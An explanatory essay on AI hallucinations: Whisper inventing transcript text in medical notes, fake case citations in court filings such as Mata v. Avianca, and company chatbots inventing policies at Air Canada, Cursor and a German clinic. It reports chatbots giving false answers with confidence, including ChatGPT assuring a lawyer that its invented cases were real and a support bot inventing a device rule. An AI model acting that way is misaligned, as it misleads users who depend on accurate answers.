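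Voice detectors also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which Silero correctly classified only 61% of a collection of environmental sounds, so many noises would still have reached Whisper. Audiobook readings are also an easy test of whether a detector cuts off real speech. It may cut off more when a patient speaks quietly or stops mid-sentence.

Retraining can also work if it changes only a small part of the model. Wang and colleagues found that 3 of the decoder's 20 attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens influence the next one, accounted for most of the inventions. They retrained only these three, on noises paired with empty transcripts. Whisper then wrote text for 15.5% of the city noises instead of nearly all of them, and its word error rate on clear readings rose only from 2.12% to 2.19%. When they retrained the whole decoder in the same way, inventions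 fell to 0.01%, but only because the model had stopped transcribing, and its word error rate reached 100%.

Aparin and colleagues used the traces of hallucination they had found in Whisper's activations to steer the program away from inventing text. This reduced large-v3's hallucination rate on noise from 87% to 27%. All these tests measure text produced from noise, so they are weaker evidence about extra sentences added after real speech, as in the mixing bowl example.

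Users often have to turn the protection on themselves. Filtering with Silero is optional in *faster whisper*, another version of the program, and the filter removes only silences longer than two seconds by default. The original program can skip silence around text it flags as possibly invented, but this option is off by default.

### Medical notes without a recording

The Associated Press investigation *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, October 2024) reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a tool built on Whisper by Nabla, a company with offices in France and the United States. Nabla had adapted Whisper to medical language, and its tool transcribes and summarises conversations between doctors and patients. The company estimated that clinicians had used the tool in seven million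 visits. OpenAI advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts", where errors could have serious consequences.

Burke and Schellmann also spoke to software developers. One had found inventions in about half of more than 100 hours of transcripts, and another in nearly all of the 26,000 transcripts he had made. These are informal counts, and Schellmann also co-wrote the AphasiaBank study, so the two investigations aren't fully independent. The high numbers are still compatible with the 1.4% rate, which applies to segments of about ten seconds. If each ten-second segment had an independent 1.4% chance of containing an invention, about 72% of 15-minute recordings and about 99% of hour-long ones would contain at least one. These percentages are for Whisper as it was in early 2023. Nabla's adapted version may have done better, but the article gives no error rate for it.

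Nabla's tool deletes the original audio for "data safety reasons", according to Martin Raison, the company's chief technology officer. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected: "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." Nabla said that no model was perfect, and that it knew Whisper could hallucinate and was working on the problem. It also said that clinicians had to edit and approve each note, but that this requirement could change.

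Recordings of medical visits raise a serious privacy concern because they can leak, and they contain things that patients may have told nobody else. The article describes a California lawmaker, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who refused to let a health network give technology companies the audio of her child's appointment.

Deleting the recording rules out almost every method that researchers have used to find Whisper's errors. Nobody can listen to the audio, run it through Whisper again or check with a voice detector whether anyone was speaking. If the transcript still exists, a reviewer can compare it with the note and find mistakes in the summary. But if Whisper has added a drug to the transcript, the same drug will appear in the note, and the two will agree. The company also can't measure its error rate on past visits or, when its engineers discover an error, find out which notes it affected.

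The only remaining check is the memory of the people in the room. A doctor who reads the note a few minutes later may well notice a drug that nobody mentioned. If a dispute arises a year later, neither doctor nor patient is likely to remember the conversation well enough to settle it. People who are deaf or hard of hearing have a similar problem with Whisper's captions from the start, since they can't compare them with the sound.

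### Error counts for AI note-takers

AI note-takers for clinics, often called AI scribes, have since spread well beyond Nabla. They don't necessarily use Whisper, and errors can also occur after transcription. The review *For the record* distinguishes transcribing, which should be faithful to what people said, from writing the note, which requires judgment about what to leave out.

Published error rates appear to conflict. *Beyond human ears* cites hallucination rates of around 1–3% and warns that studies define the term differently. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians who audited their own notes found hallucinations and omissions infrequent. But in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of surveyed staff said they had seen hallucinations, including invented drug allergies and blood pressure readings.

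Most of the difference could come from what each study counted. If 1% of notes contain an invention, a clinician who uses the tool for 200 notes has an 87% chance of getting at least one. A large share of staff could therefore have seen the problem even if the rate per note is low. Only 20% of the staff who had seen it said that it happened frequently.

*Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a clinic where the scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care, an error that is easy to catch. The clinic also once found "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft, after a patient had described a history of cancer. A cardiologist would not normally give that advice, but the line looks ordinary in a medical note, and a busy reader could easily miss it.

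Omissions are harder still to notice because nothing on the page looks odd. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* tested six products for primary care and found omissions in all of them. Clinicians also systematically review only part of what the tools produce. In the pilot for *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and formally rated 356 of them, or 4.7%.

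Researchers can count errors more exactly when they have an independent record. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that processes video as well as sound on simulated interviews about patients' medicines. The researchers checked all 2,160 pieces of information against reference notes prepared by people and found 46 errors, about 2%, of which 36 were wrong entries and 10 were omissions. In one case, the scribe recorded no known allergies for a patient who was allergic to prawns.

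A doctor who read only that note would have had no reason to question it. Clinics could make such errors easier to find by keeping each recording until the doctor has approved the note. With patients' consent, they could also keep a random sample for longer so that someone other than the doctor can compare it with the notes.

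## ChatGPT's invented court cases

A court filing is easier to check than a medical note without a recording, because anyone with access to the law reports can look up the decisions it cites. In the New York case Mata v. Avianca, the other side searched for the cited decisions and found none, but the lawyers who had cited them took another ten weeks to admit that they came from ChatGPT. Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes what happened in that time.

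Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs airlines' liability. Mata's lawyers wanted a precedent showing that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline. One of them, Steven Schwartz, did the research and writing. He could not practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the papers.

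Their firm's research service gave only limited access to federal cases, so Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and thought was a "super search engine". He first asked it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline, and it produced general statements about the law without naming a case. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases. Language models tend to guess when they lack an answer, and ChatGPT supplied decisions with names, courts and citations. Six of the decisions his side later submitted to the court did not exist.

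### From the filing to the penalty

LoDuca signed the filing on 1 March 2023 under penalty of perjury. He had read it for style but had not looked up any of the decisions it cited.

On 15 March Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they had found did not support Mata's argument. They listed seven missing decisions by name. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it, but he later testified that he had thought the cases might be unpublished or hard to get. The lawyers did not withdraw the filing.

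The court also searched for the cases and could not find them. On 11 and 12 April it ordered LoDuca to supply copies of nine decisions and warned that it would otherwise dismiss the suit. On 25 April he filed copies or excerpts of eight, which Schwartz had put together, and reported that he could not find the ninth. ChatGPT had invented six of the eight. In the accompanying affidavit, LoDuca stated that the texts might be incomplete because they came from an "online database", which he did not name.

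On 4 May Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions, and on 25 May Schwartz finally told the court about ChatGPT. On 22 June Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented decision.

Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He wrote that the record would look quite different if they had told the truth soon after 15 March. The penalty was therefore mainly for what they did after the first warning, and less for believing ChatGPT.

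### What the fake Varghese decision looked like

Schwartz's most useful precedent was "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd., 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)". This is the correct format for a decision that begins on page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series, and that the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit issued in 2019. The text included a docket number and the names of three real judges, and it discussed exactly the question of bankruptcy and deadlines that Schwartz had asked about.

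Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who collects cases of this kind, points out in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that legal citations always follow the same pattern, so a program can fill it in with anything.

The Federal Reporter page cited for Varghese belongs to J.D. v. Azar, a decision of a different court, and the docket number belongs to Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General. One of the three judges named sat on the Fifth Circuit, but this was weaker evidence that the case was invented, because appeals judges sometimes hear cases in other circuits. The Eleventh Circuit's clerk confirmed that nobody called Varghese had been a party there since electronic filing began in 2010.

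The text was also incoherent. It mentioned a claim by Susan Varghese over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then described Anish Varghese's complaint about losing his seat on an overbooked flight from Bangkok. His bankruptcy was first under Chapter 7 of the bankruptcy code and later, without explanation, under Chapter 13. The decision stopped without a conclusion. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish" and noted that LoDuca would have seen the problem by reading the opening passages. Another invented decision, Petersen v. Iran Air, confused the District of Columbia with the state of Washington and cited itself as a precedent.

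The invented Varghese decision referred to six other decisions that did not exist as cited. One was Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines, the case that LoDuca could not supply. The US Supreme Court did decide a case with that name in 1996, but it had a different citation and did not concern bankruptcy.

### Asking ChatGPT whether the cases were real

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case and whether the others were fake. It answered that they were real and that he could find them on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases of US law. In his first affidavit, he cited this exchange as a reason he had trusted the cases. Two weeks later, he told the court that he had asked only after the order of 4 May, when he already suspected the cases were fake. Castel treated the conflicting accounts as further evidence of bad faith.

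ChatGPT's answer was weak evidence that Varghese existed, no matter when the lawyer asked. ChatGPT generated likely text, as it had when it supplied the case, without checking the law reports. "Yes, it exists" is a likely reply to a question about a case with a proper name and citation. A model's confirmation of its own output is therefore not an independent check.

By then Schwartz had looked up the citation to Varghese and, as he testified, "couldn't find it". He had also confirmed two of ChatGPT's other cases on his firm's research service, so he knew what a successful search looked like. Castel could not tell whether the failed search came before both filings, on 1 March and 25 April, or only before the second.

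The chatbot's assurance was much weaker evidence than the failed database search, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose half the cases a chatbot supplies are real. When asked whether each case is real, it answers yes for 95% of the real ones and 90% of the invented ones. A "yes" raises the probability that a case is real from 50% to 95 / (95 + 90), or about 51%. Suppose also that a database search finds 90% of the real cases and none of the invented ones. A failed search lowers the probability from 50% to 10 / (10 + 100), or about 9%.

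Schwartz blamed the failed search on his limited access, and databases do have gaps. But the explanation that a case might be unpublished made little sense when its citation gave a page number in the Federal Reporter, which prints published decisions. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence, may well describe Schwartz's behavior in February 2023, when ChatGPT was new and he had heard of it only from the press and his family. It poorly explains his behavior in April, after his opponents and the court had both failed to find the cases. Castel concluded that by then Schwartz was avoiding the truth.

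Lawyers still use chatbots to check or correct their own output. In a Louisiana injury case, a law clerk found invented quotations in a lawyer's first draft. According to The Straits Times, the lawyer asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were misrepresented or missing from the decisions cited, and in May 2026 he fined the lawyer $1,000.

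### Three rounds of AI review in Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

A trademark case in the same New York court had a much worse outcome for the client. The toy company Flycatcher had sued several sellers, including Affable Avenue, whose lawyer was Steven Feldman. In June 2025 Feldman filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the suit. The brief cited 60 cases, and Judge Katherine Polk Failla found in *Opinion and Order* of 5 February 2026 that 14 of them did not exist. Feldman gave the same count at a hearing.

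He said the brief had been through three rounds of AI review. He had found cases through Google and run some of his arguments through vLex, a research service with AI features. He then used a citation checker called Paxton AI and finally "ran [the brief] through AI to check again". He admitted that he had never fully checked the citations himself.

If each round had independently caught 80% of the invented cases, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, would have survived all three, so a brief that ended up with 14 would have had to start with 1,750. If Feldman's account is true, the programs must have been bad at this task or missed the same cases. He had told another lawyer that his tools did not verify Westlaw citations. He also suggested that the automated check had introduced the errors. Failla found that explanation incoherent and concluded that AI had invented the cases and Feldman had not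 verified them.

Joel MacMull, the lawyer for another defendant, noticed the errors within two days. He emailed Feldman a list and gave him a chance to withdraw the brief. Feldman instead asked MacMull to check a new draft, so MacMull reported the matter to the court.

Feldman's written explanation to the judge contained another false citation. He distinguished his conduct from that of the lawyers in Mata v. Avianca and attributed a quotation to that decision, but the words came from an article about it. In August, while awaiting the hearing, he filed a third document that cited a nonexistent case, "Himmelstein v. Comcast". The Himmelstein decision he needed was real, and he had cited it correctly in an earlier letter.

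Failla did not object to lawyers using AI. She applied a rule from Park v. Kim, a 2024 decision of the federal appeals court for New York, that lawyers must at least read the cases they cite and so confirm that they exist. She would have found that Feldman broke it even if she had believed everything he said about his method. He could have used Westlaw or Lexis at a bar association's library, but said he did not have time to go.

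Failla entered a default judgment against Affable Avenue, so the company lost without a decision on the merits of its defence. The court has yet to set the damages. Failla reasoned that the law binds clients to what their lawyers do, and that warnings had not stopped Feldman from filing more false citations. The judgment looks hard on a client who presumably had no way of knowing that the citations were false. The client's remaining remedy is presumably to sue its lawyer for malpractice, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) remarks.

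On 9 October 2026 the judge also ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 for MacMull's work on the false citations. According to the National Law Review (2026), she reduced the fees by 10%, mainly because Feldman practised alone and could not afford much. The same article argues that such awards give opposing lawyers a financial reason to look for invented cases.

Opposing lawyers already had a strong reason to check citations, since exposing a false one helps them win. They found the errors in two weeks in Mata and in two days in Flycatcher. A patient's medical note has no opposing reader with a similar reason to look for errors.

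### Real cases cited for things they do not say

Avianca's lawyers had complained about the real cases in the filing as well as the invented ones. Castel agreed with them. Of the real decisions that Schwartz had cited, only one fully supported the point he cited it for, and another supported it in part. The fake Varghese decision also mixed real cases with invented ones. Its errors fall into three kinds, which need different checks:

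| Error | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp. | Look up the citation |
| The case exists but the quotation does not | El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng | Search the decision for the words |
| The case and citation are right, but the decision does not support the point | Begier v. I.R.S. | Read the decision |

The first check takes seconds, and a program can do it by comparing citations with a database. The second takes little longer if the lawyer can get the full text. The third takes time and requires legal knowledge.

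Varghese cited Begier, a 1990 Supreme Court decision, on the automatic stay, the rule that halts other legal proceedings when somebody files for bankruptcy. Begier is a real bankruptcy case and the citation is correct, but the decision was about whether a trustee could recover certain payments from the tax authority, and it did not discuss the stay. A checker who clicked on the link and skimmed the first page would probably have missed the error. A misused case is harder to catch than an invented one because a search for it finds a real decision.

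There is also no sharp line between a false reading and an ambitious one. Lawyers legitimately argue that an old decision covers a new situation, and opponents regularly accuse each other of stretching precedents. A program that flagged every doubtful reading would raise many false alarms. A judge who finds a misused case also can't easily tell whether a chatbot or the lawyer misread it, while an invented case name and page number strongly suggest a chatbot. Counts of AI errors in court filings therefore probably miss more misread cases than invented ones.

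### Research tools that look up sources

Several companies sell lawyers AI tools that are supposed to avoid invented cases by using retrieval-augmented generation. The tool first searches a database of real decisions for passages relevant to the question, then gives them to a language model, which writes an answer and cites them. This makes the model less likely to invent a case outright, but the search can return the wrong passages, and the model can misstate what a passage says.

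Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested AI legal research tools in 2024, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) quotes their results. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI gave misleading or false information in more than one in six answers, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so in about a third. All three did better than GPT-4, a general model of the time that answered without the legal databases. The range of 17% to 33% covers misleading information of any kind, not only invented cases.

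Lawyers and librarians still quote these figures, but the products have changed since. Charlotin calls the study "old and outdated" in LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) and points out that its authors acknowledged even then that they hadn't tested newer models. He has an interest in the matter because he has developed a program that checks citations, but he is right about the study's age. The study supports the general point that looking up sources does not guarantee a correct answer, but it can't show how often today's tools fail.

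Courts have seen such failures since. In April 2026 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit dealt with one involving a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI assistant. According to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, the judges warned that even tools from trusted providers can make errors.

Princeton CITP's newer *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* tested eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT on about 100 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. The error rate fell sharply from the GPT-3.5 models to the early GPT-4o models but later rose, and GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations. Newer models also cited more cases per document, including more obscure ones that take longer to check.

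This 6.57% is a share of citations, while the much higher Stanford figures from Magesh and colleagues are shares of answers, so the two can't be compared directly. The Princeton documents averaged about ten citations each. If each citation had an independent 6.57% chance of being invented, about half of documents with ten citations would contain at least one invented citation. The real share is probably lower, because invented citations tend to come in groups, but a lawyer who files such a document without checking it still takes a large risk.

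### What Charlotin's database counts

The number of known cases has grown quickly since Mata. Charlotin's public database contained 712 decisions at the end of 2025, and courts issued about 90% of them that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin's site listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. Vaquill AI reports that the total reached 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 from the United States.

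Most of the people responsible were not lawyers. Vaquill AI counted 885 US entries for people who represented themselves and 587 that involved a lawyer. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2025) analysed the US cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms were small or had only one lawyer. Such firms may be less able to pay for the big legal databases. Schwartz's firm had neither Westlaw nor LexisNexis, and Feldman had given up a subscription because of the price. Alternatively, large firms may use chatbots just as much but catch more of the errors before filing.

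Nobody can calculate an error rate from these numbers. Charlotin lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, along with a few in which it only suspected AI use. A false citation appears there only if somebody notices it, the court writes about it, and Charlotin hears of the decision. Suppose 1,000 filings contain invented cases, readers notice 20% of them, and judges mention half of those. The database can then contain at most 100. If readers start noticing 40%, the maximum doubles to 200, even though lawyers are making no more errors. An error rate would also require the total number of filings that involve AI, which nobody knows.

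Counts of known US cases vary by source. For the start of June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports 1,058 cases in Charlotin's database, 889 cases with a warning label on Lexis, and 797 cases with a warning label on Westlaw.

The rise now seems to have levelled off. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports research that found the worldwide number of cases fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. The database's totals fit a plateau, growing by about 5.3 entries a day between the end of December and mid-May and by about 5.0 a day from then until 10 October. These totals can include older decisions that Charlotin found late, so they would be slow to show a real decline.

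Fewer cases could mean that lawyers are checking their citations more carefully, that chatbots are inventing fewer cases, or that judges have stopped writing about every instance. The number is still high. Vaquill AI counted 361 US entries involving lawyers in roughly the first nine months of 2026, compared with 207 in all of 2025 and 4 in 2023.

Penalties vary widely. In the US entries that involve a lawyer and give a dollar amount, the median penalty is $3,000 and the highest is about $110,000. Much like Castel in 2023, several appeals courts have said they would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been honest once the problem came up.

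### When judges and databases repeat the error

Checking a citation works only if the official record is sound, and judges have started to put invented material into it. In a case about diversity teaching in Mississippi's public schools, a federal judge issued an order that contained a nonexistent appeals decision, made-up extracts from state law and statements by people who did not exist. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a law clerk had used an AI tool and that the judge called the errors "clerical". The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit disagreed, and in October 2026 it set aside his later injunction and gave the case to another judge.

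An invented case is more dangerous in a court order than in a brief, because no opponent reviews the order before the court issues it, and lawyers can then cite the order as law.

Even Castel's warning about Varghese briefly put the fake decision into legal databases. He attached it to his sanctions order, marked as something nobody should cite. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both copied its full text along with the order and added links to the cases it cited. For a few days in June 2023, a lawyer who searched for the words of Varghese could have found them in the databases where ChatGPT had told Schwartz to look. The companies then replaced the text with an image of it, which can't be searched.

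## Company chatbots that invented a policy

A customer who asks a company's chatbot about the company's rules can usually check the answer only against the company's website, which the chatbot is part of, whereas a lawyer who doubts a chatbot's citation can look it up in a database that someone else runs.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. According to the chatbot's answer, customers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by sending a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to the airline's page about them, which ruled out claims after travel.

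The dispute went to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. According to its decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt paid the full fare in both directions and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Air Canada employees later explained that the airline did not allow such claims. Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails in December and February, and on 5 February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot.

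### Why nothing looked wrong to the airline

Moffatt had asked the chatbot a question, received an answer and bought two tickets. A conversation like this counts as a success by response times and failed requests, and even more so by sales. The refund claim also looked like an ordinary claim that broke the written policy. The error became visible only when somebody compared the chatbot's answer with the policy, nearly three months after the conversation. Without a screenshot, Moffatt would have found it much harder to prove what the chatbot had said.

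Air Canada could have found the error much earlier by having an employee ask the chatbot about each fare rule and compare the answers with the policy pages. An airline has a limited number of fare rules, whereas nobody can test a general chatbot on every obscure fact.

The airline didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. Goldman's *A customer support AI went rogue* (2025), a Fortune article, cites a software executive who counts the chatbot among "hallucinating AI chatbots", but the decision doesn't establish that it used a language model. An employee may have written the answer in advance, in which case everyone who asked the same question could have received it.

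### The airline's defence and the award

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, interpreted this as, in effect, a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "remarkable". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

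Rivers found that Air Canada had made a negligent misrepresentation. This finding requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada objected that the correct rule was on another page. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

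The decision is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. It comes from a small-claims tribunal, and the airline defended itself badly. The airline relied on terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its tickets, but did not submit the text. A company that produced its contract and records of its chatbot tests would have a better chance.

Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. By the decision's own figures, the damages are $20 too low. The tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38, which add up to $1,640.36, but Rivers used $1,630.36. He also added up the reduced fare for the first flight as $474.23, when its parts come to $464.23.

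### Cursor's login rule

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, noticed that it logged them out when they switched between devices. One of them wrote to customer support, and an AI bot named "Sam" replied with a rule that Cursor did not have. According to eWeek, the reply limited each subscription to a single device and called this "a core security feature".

The user posted about the reply on Hacker News and Reddit. Other users believed the rule was real, and some said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, then wrote on Reddit that the policy did not exist and that a "front-line AI support bot" had given an incorrect response. According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which relays a report by The Register, the logouts came from a bug in how the program managed sessions. The company fixed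 the bug, refunded the user and began labelling AI replies to support emails.

Cursor's error came out within days, probably because many users had the same problem and discussed it on the same forums, whereas Moffatt was dealing with the airline alone. Cursor's users also had no page to check the rule against. If they had searched the website and found nothing, they could have assumed the rule was too new to be listed.

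The false reply also hid a real bug. Companies learn about bugs partly from support requests, and a customer who is told that the logouts are intended has no reason to keep reporting them. The new labels tell customers that they are not dealing with a person, but like a standard warning under every answer, they don't show which replies are false.

### Answering from company documents

Companies try to prevent such inventions by grounding the bot, which means giving it their own documents to answer from. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, which the legal research tools also use. *Finetune-RAG* (2025) explains that the search component, called the retriever, passes only the k most relevant documents to the language model. The developers choose k. When a rule changes, the company can replace a document instead of retraining the model.

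Suppose a furniture shop has a bot like this, with k set to 2. A customer writes: "I've slept on my new mattress for a week and it's too soft. Can I send it back?" The retriever scores each passage by how close its meaning is to the question:

| Passage | Score |
|---|---|
| Old promotion: "Sleep on it for 100 nights. Too soft? Send it back." | 0.84 |
| General returns page: "You can return items within 30 days." | 0.77 |
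| Mattress page: "We cannot accept mattresses after you remove the seal." | 0.71 |

The mattress page has the rule that applies, but that page comes third, so the model never receives it. The bot tells the customer that the trial lasts 100 nights. It may even link to the promotion, which will support the answer.

The shop now raises k to 3, so the model receives the right rule together with two passages that contradict it. Nothing in the text shows that the promotion has ended. The model may pick the right rule, but the shop can't count on that, so it deletes the promotion and adds the mattress exception to the returns page. The next customer asks who pays to collect a faulty mattress, which none of the documents cover. The bot should say that it doesn't know. If it guesses, it may promise free collection within five days, because that sounds like something a furniture shop would offer.

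Researchers have documented all three failures. *Graph Topology Meets Energy-Driven Pathfinding* (2026) analysed 200 wrong answers in a question-answering test and found that in 149 of them (74.5%), the retriever had not returned any document containing the necessary evidence. The sample contained only errors and the questions did not come from customers, so the figure doesn't measure how often a shop's bot is wrong. It suggests that a better language model would not help much if the search stayed the same. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (2024) lists questions that the documents can't answer and passages that contradict each other. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of these systems, hallucinations also occur when a passage is on the right topic but lacks the fact that the customer needs.

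Retrieving more text can make a model's factual errors worse if the documents are irrelevant, as *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) warns. Even with the right passage, a model may cite a document that doesn't support its answer or follow what it learned in training instead. *Understanding and Debugging Failures in N-Gram-Based Generative Retrieval* (2026) lists both problems. For example, if most online mattress shops offer a trial period, a model may tell a customer that a particular shop does too, even when the retrieved policy rules it out.

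Developers can add a step in which a language model checks whether the retrieved passages are sufficient to answer the question. The work on the 200 wrong answers includes instructions telling the model to be strict and to name any missing information. In the mattress example, this step could catch the question about collection, because no passage mentions it. It would probably miss the first error, because the old promotion fully answers the customer's question and the model can't check for a rule that the retriever left out.

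### A clinic's chatbot and its invented specialists

A German company's chatbot gave false qualifications for two doctors, possibly because it lacked the correct information. The chatbot answered questions and booked appointments on the website of Aesthetify, which offers cosmetic treatments. The company's two managing directors, who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", are doctors without specialist training. In April 2025, the chatbot received three questions about their qualifications. It described them first as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then in aesthetic medicine, and finally in aesthetic treatments. The last two specialist titles don't exist in Germany. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment.

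The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued and has published the judgment. The company claimed that the developer had trained the bot only on the company's website texts and FAQs, stored in a database for retrieval. Both sides agreed that these texts contained nothing false about the two directors, but nobody proved that the bot had used only these texts. The website advertised some of the company's other doctors as specialists, so the bot may have transferred a colleague's title to the directors.

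After the association's warning letter, the company switched the bot off. It then instructed the bot to answer neutrally when asked about specialists and added a filter that suppresses the word "Facharzt" (specialist). This stopped the false claims, but the filter presumably also blocks true statements about the doctors who have the title.

### Rulings and guidance since 2025

On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held Aesthetify liable. The company had argued that the bot worked autonomously, but the judges replied that the company had put it into operation and set its limits, and that the quick repair showed it had enough control. They said patients would obviously ask about qualifications, so the company should have made sure before the launch that the bot would not give wrong answers. The company faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each further violation. The judges allowed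 an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the ruling was not final as of June 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) similarly tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. It recommends that an experienced person regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers. Companies that break consumer law risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

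DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no comparable ruling in the United States as of June. A 2025 California law prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but they can still argue that the claimant was partly at fault. The firm suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable, meaning liable even if they were not careless. That description fits the Hamm ruling better than Moffatt, where Rivers found a lack of reasonable care, although he required little evidence for it.

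A Chinese court, by contrast, ruled against the user. Sixth Tone reports that a man named Liang asked a general chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. When he presented evidence against it, the chatbot promised him compensation if it was wrong and suggested that he sue. He sued, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed his claim in January 2026. According to CADE's *Chinese court rules AI developer not automatically liable for hallucination errors*, a chatbot's developer is liable for such output only if the claimant proves fault and concrete damage. The ruling is compatible with Moffatt, because a developer can't know every fact about every university, while an airline knows its own refund rules.

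### Should the customer have checked?

Air Canada had a reasonable point that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by clicking its link. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* accepts that offering a chatbot does not make it reasonable to rely on every answer. Customers can also steer a bot towards the answer they want. The judges in Hamm left open whether a company is liable when a leading question provokes the error, because the questions in their case were neutral. Liang's claim was weak because he already had evidence that the campus did not exist.

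Still, the case for holding the company liable is stronger when a customer asks an ordinary question and gets a plausible answer. The company knows its rules, can test the bot before customers use it, and can correct it for everyone at once. If customers had to read the policy page after every answer, the bot would save them no time. Airline passengers also have no duty to check the bot's answers, unlike lawyers, who face sanctions for filing invented cases because checking citations is part of their job.

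Aesthetify argued that people know AI makes mistakes and therefore check its answers. The judges in Hamm saw no basis for this and thought that many customers trust a computer more than a person. Google failed with a similar argument in Munich on 28 May 2026, in a case about AI Overviews, the summaries it shows with search results. The summaries had described two publishers as running scams. The regional court, LG München I (2026), treated the summaries as Google's own content and rejected the argument that users could check the linked sources, as Android Authority's *Court actually holds Google responsible for everything AI Overviews get wrong* (2026) reports.

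Even when customers have a right to compensation, a company pays little if few of them notice the error and make a claim. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 customers the same false answer, each loses $650, and ten of them sue and win. The company pays $6,500 in damages for an error that cost its customers $650,000. Consumer associations and regulators can act before anyone proves a loss. In the Hamm case, three false answers were enough, and no patient had to show that those answers had led them to choose the clinic.

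## Why language models guess instead of saying they do not know

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave a title, the year 2002 and the right university, Carnegie Mellon. DeepSeek gave a different title, with Harvard and 2005, and Meta's Llama gave a third, with MIT and 2007. All three titles and years were wrong. Kalai finished in 2001. None of the chatbots had searched the web. Each could have answered "I don't know". The furniture shop's bot could do the same when a customer asks about a rule that its documents don't cover.

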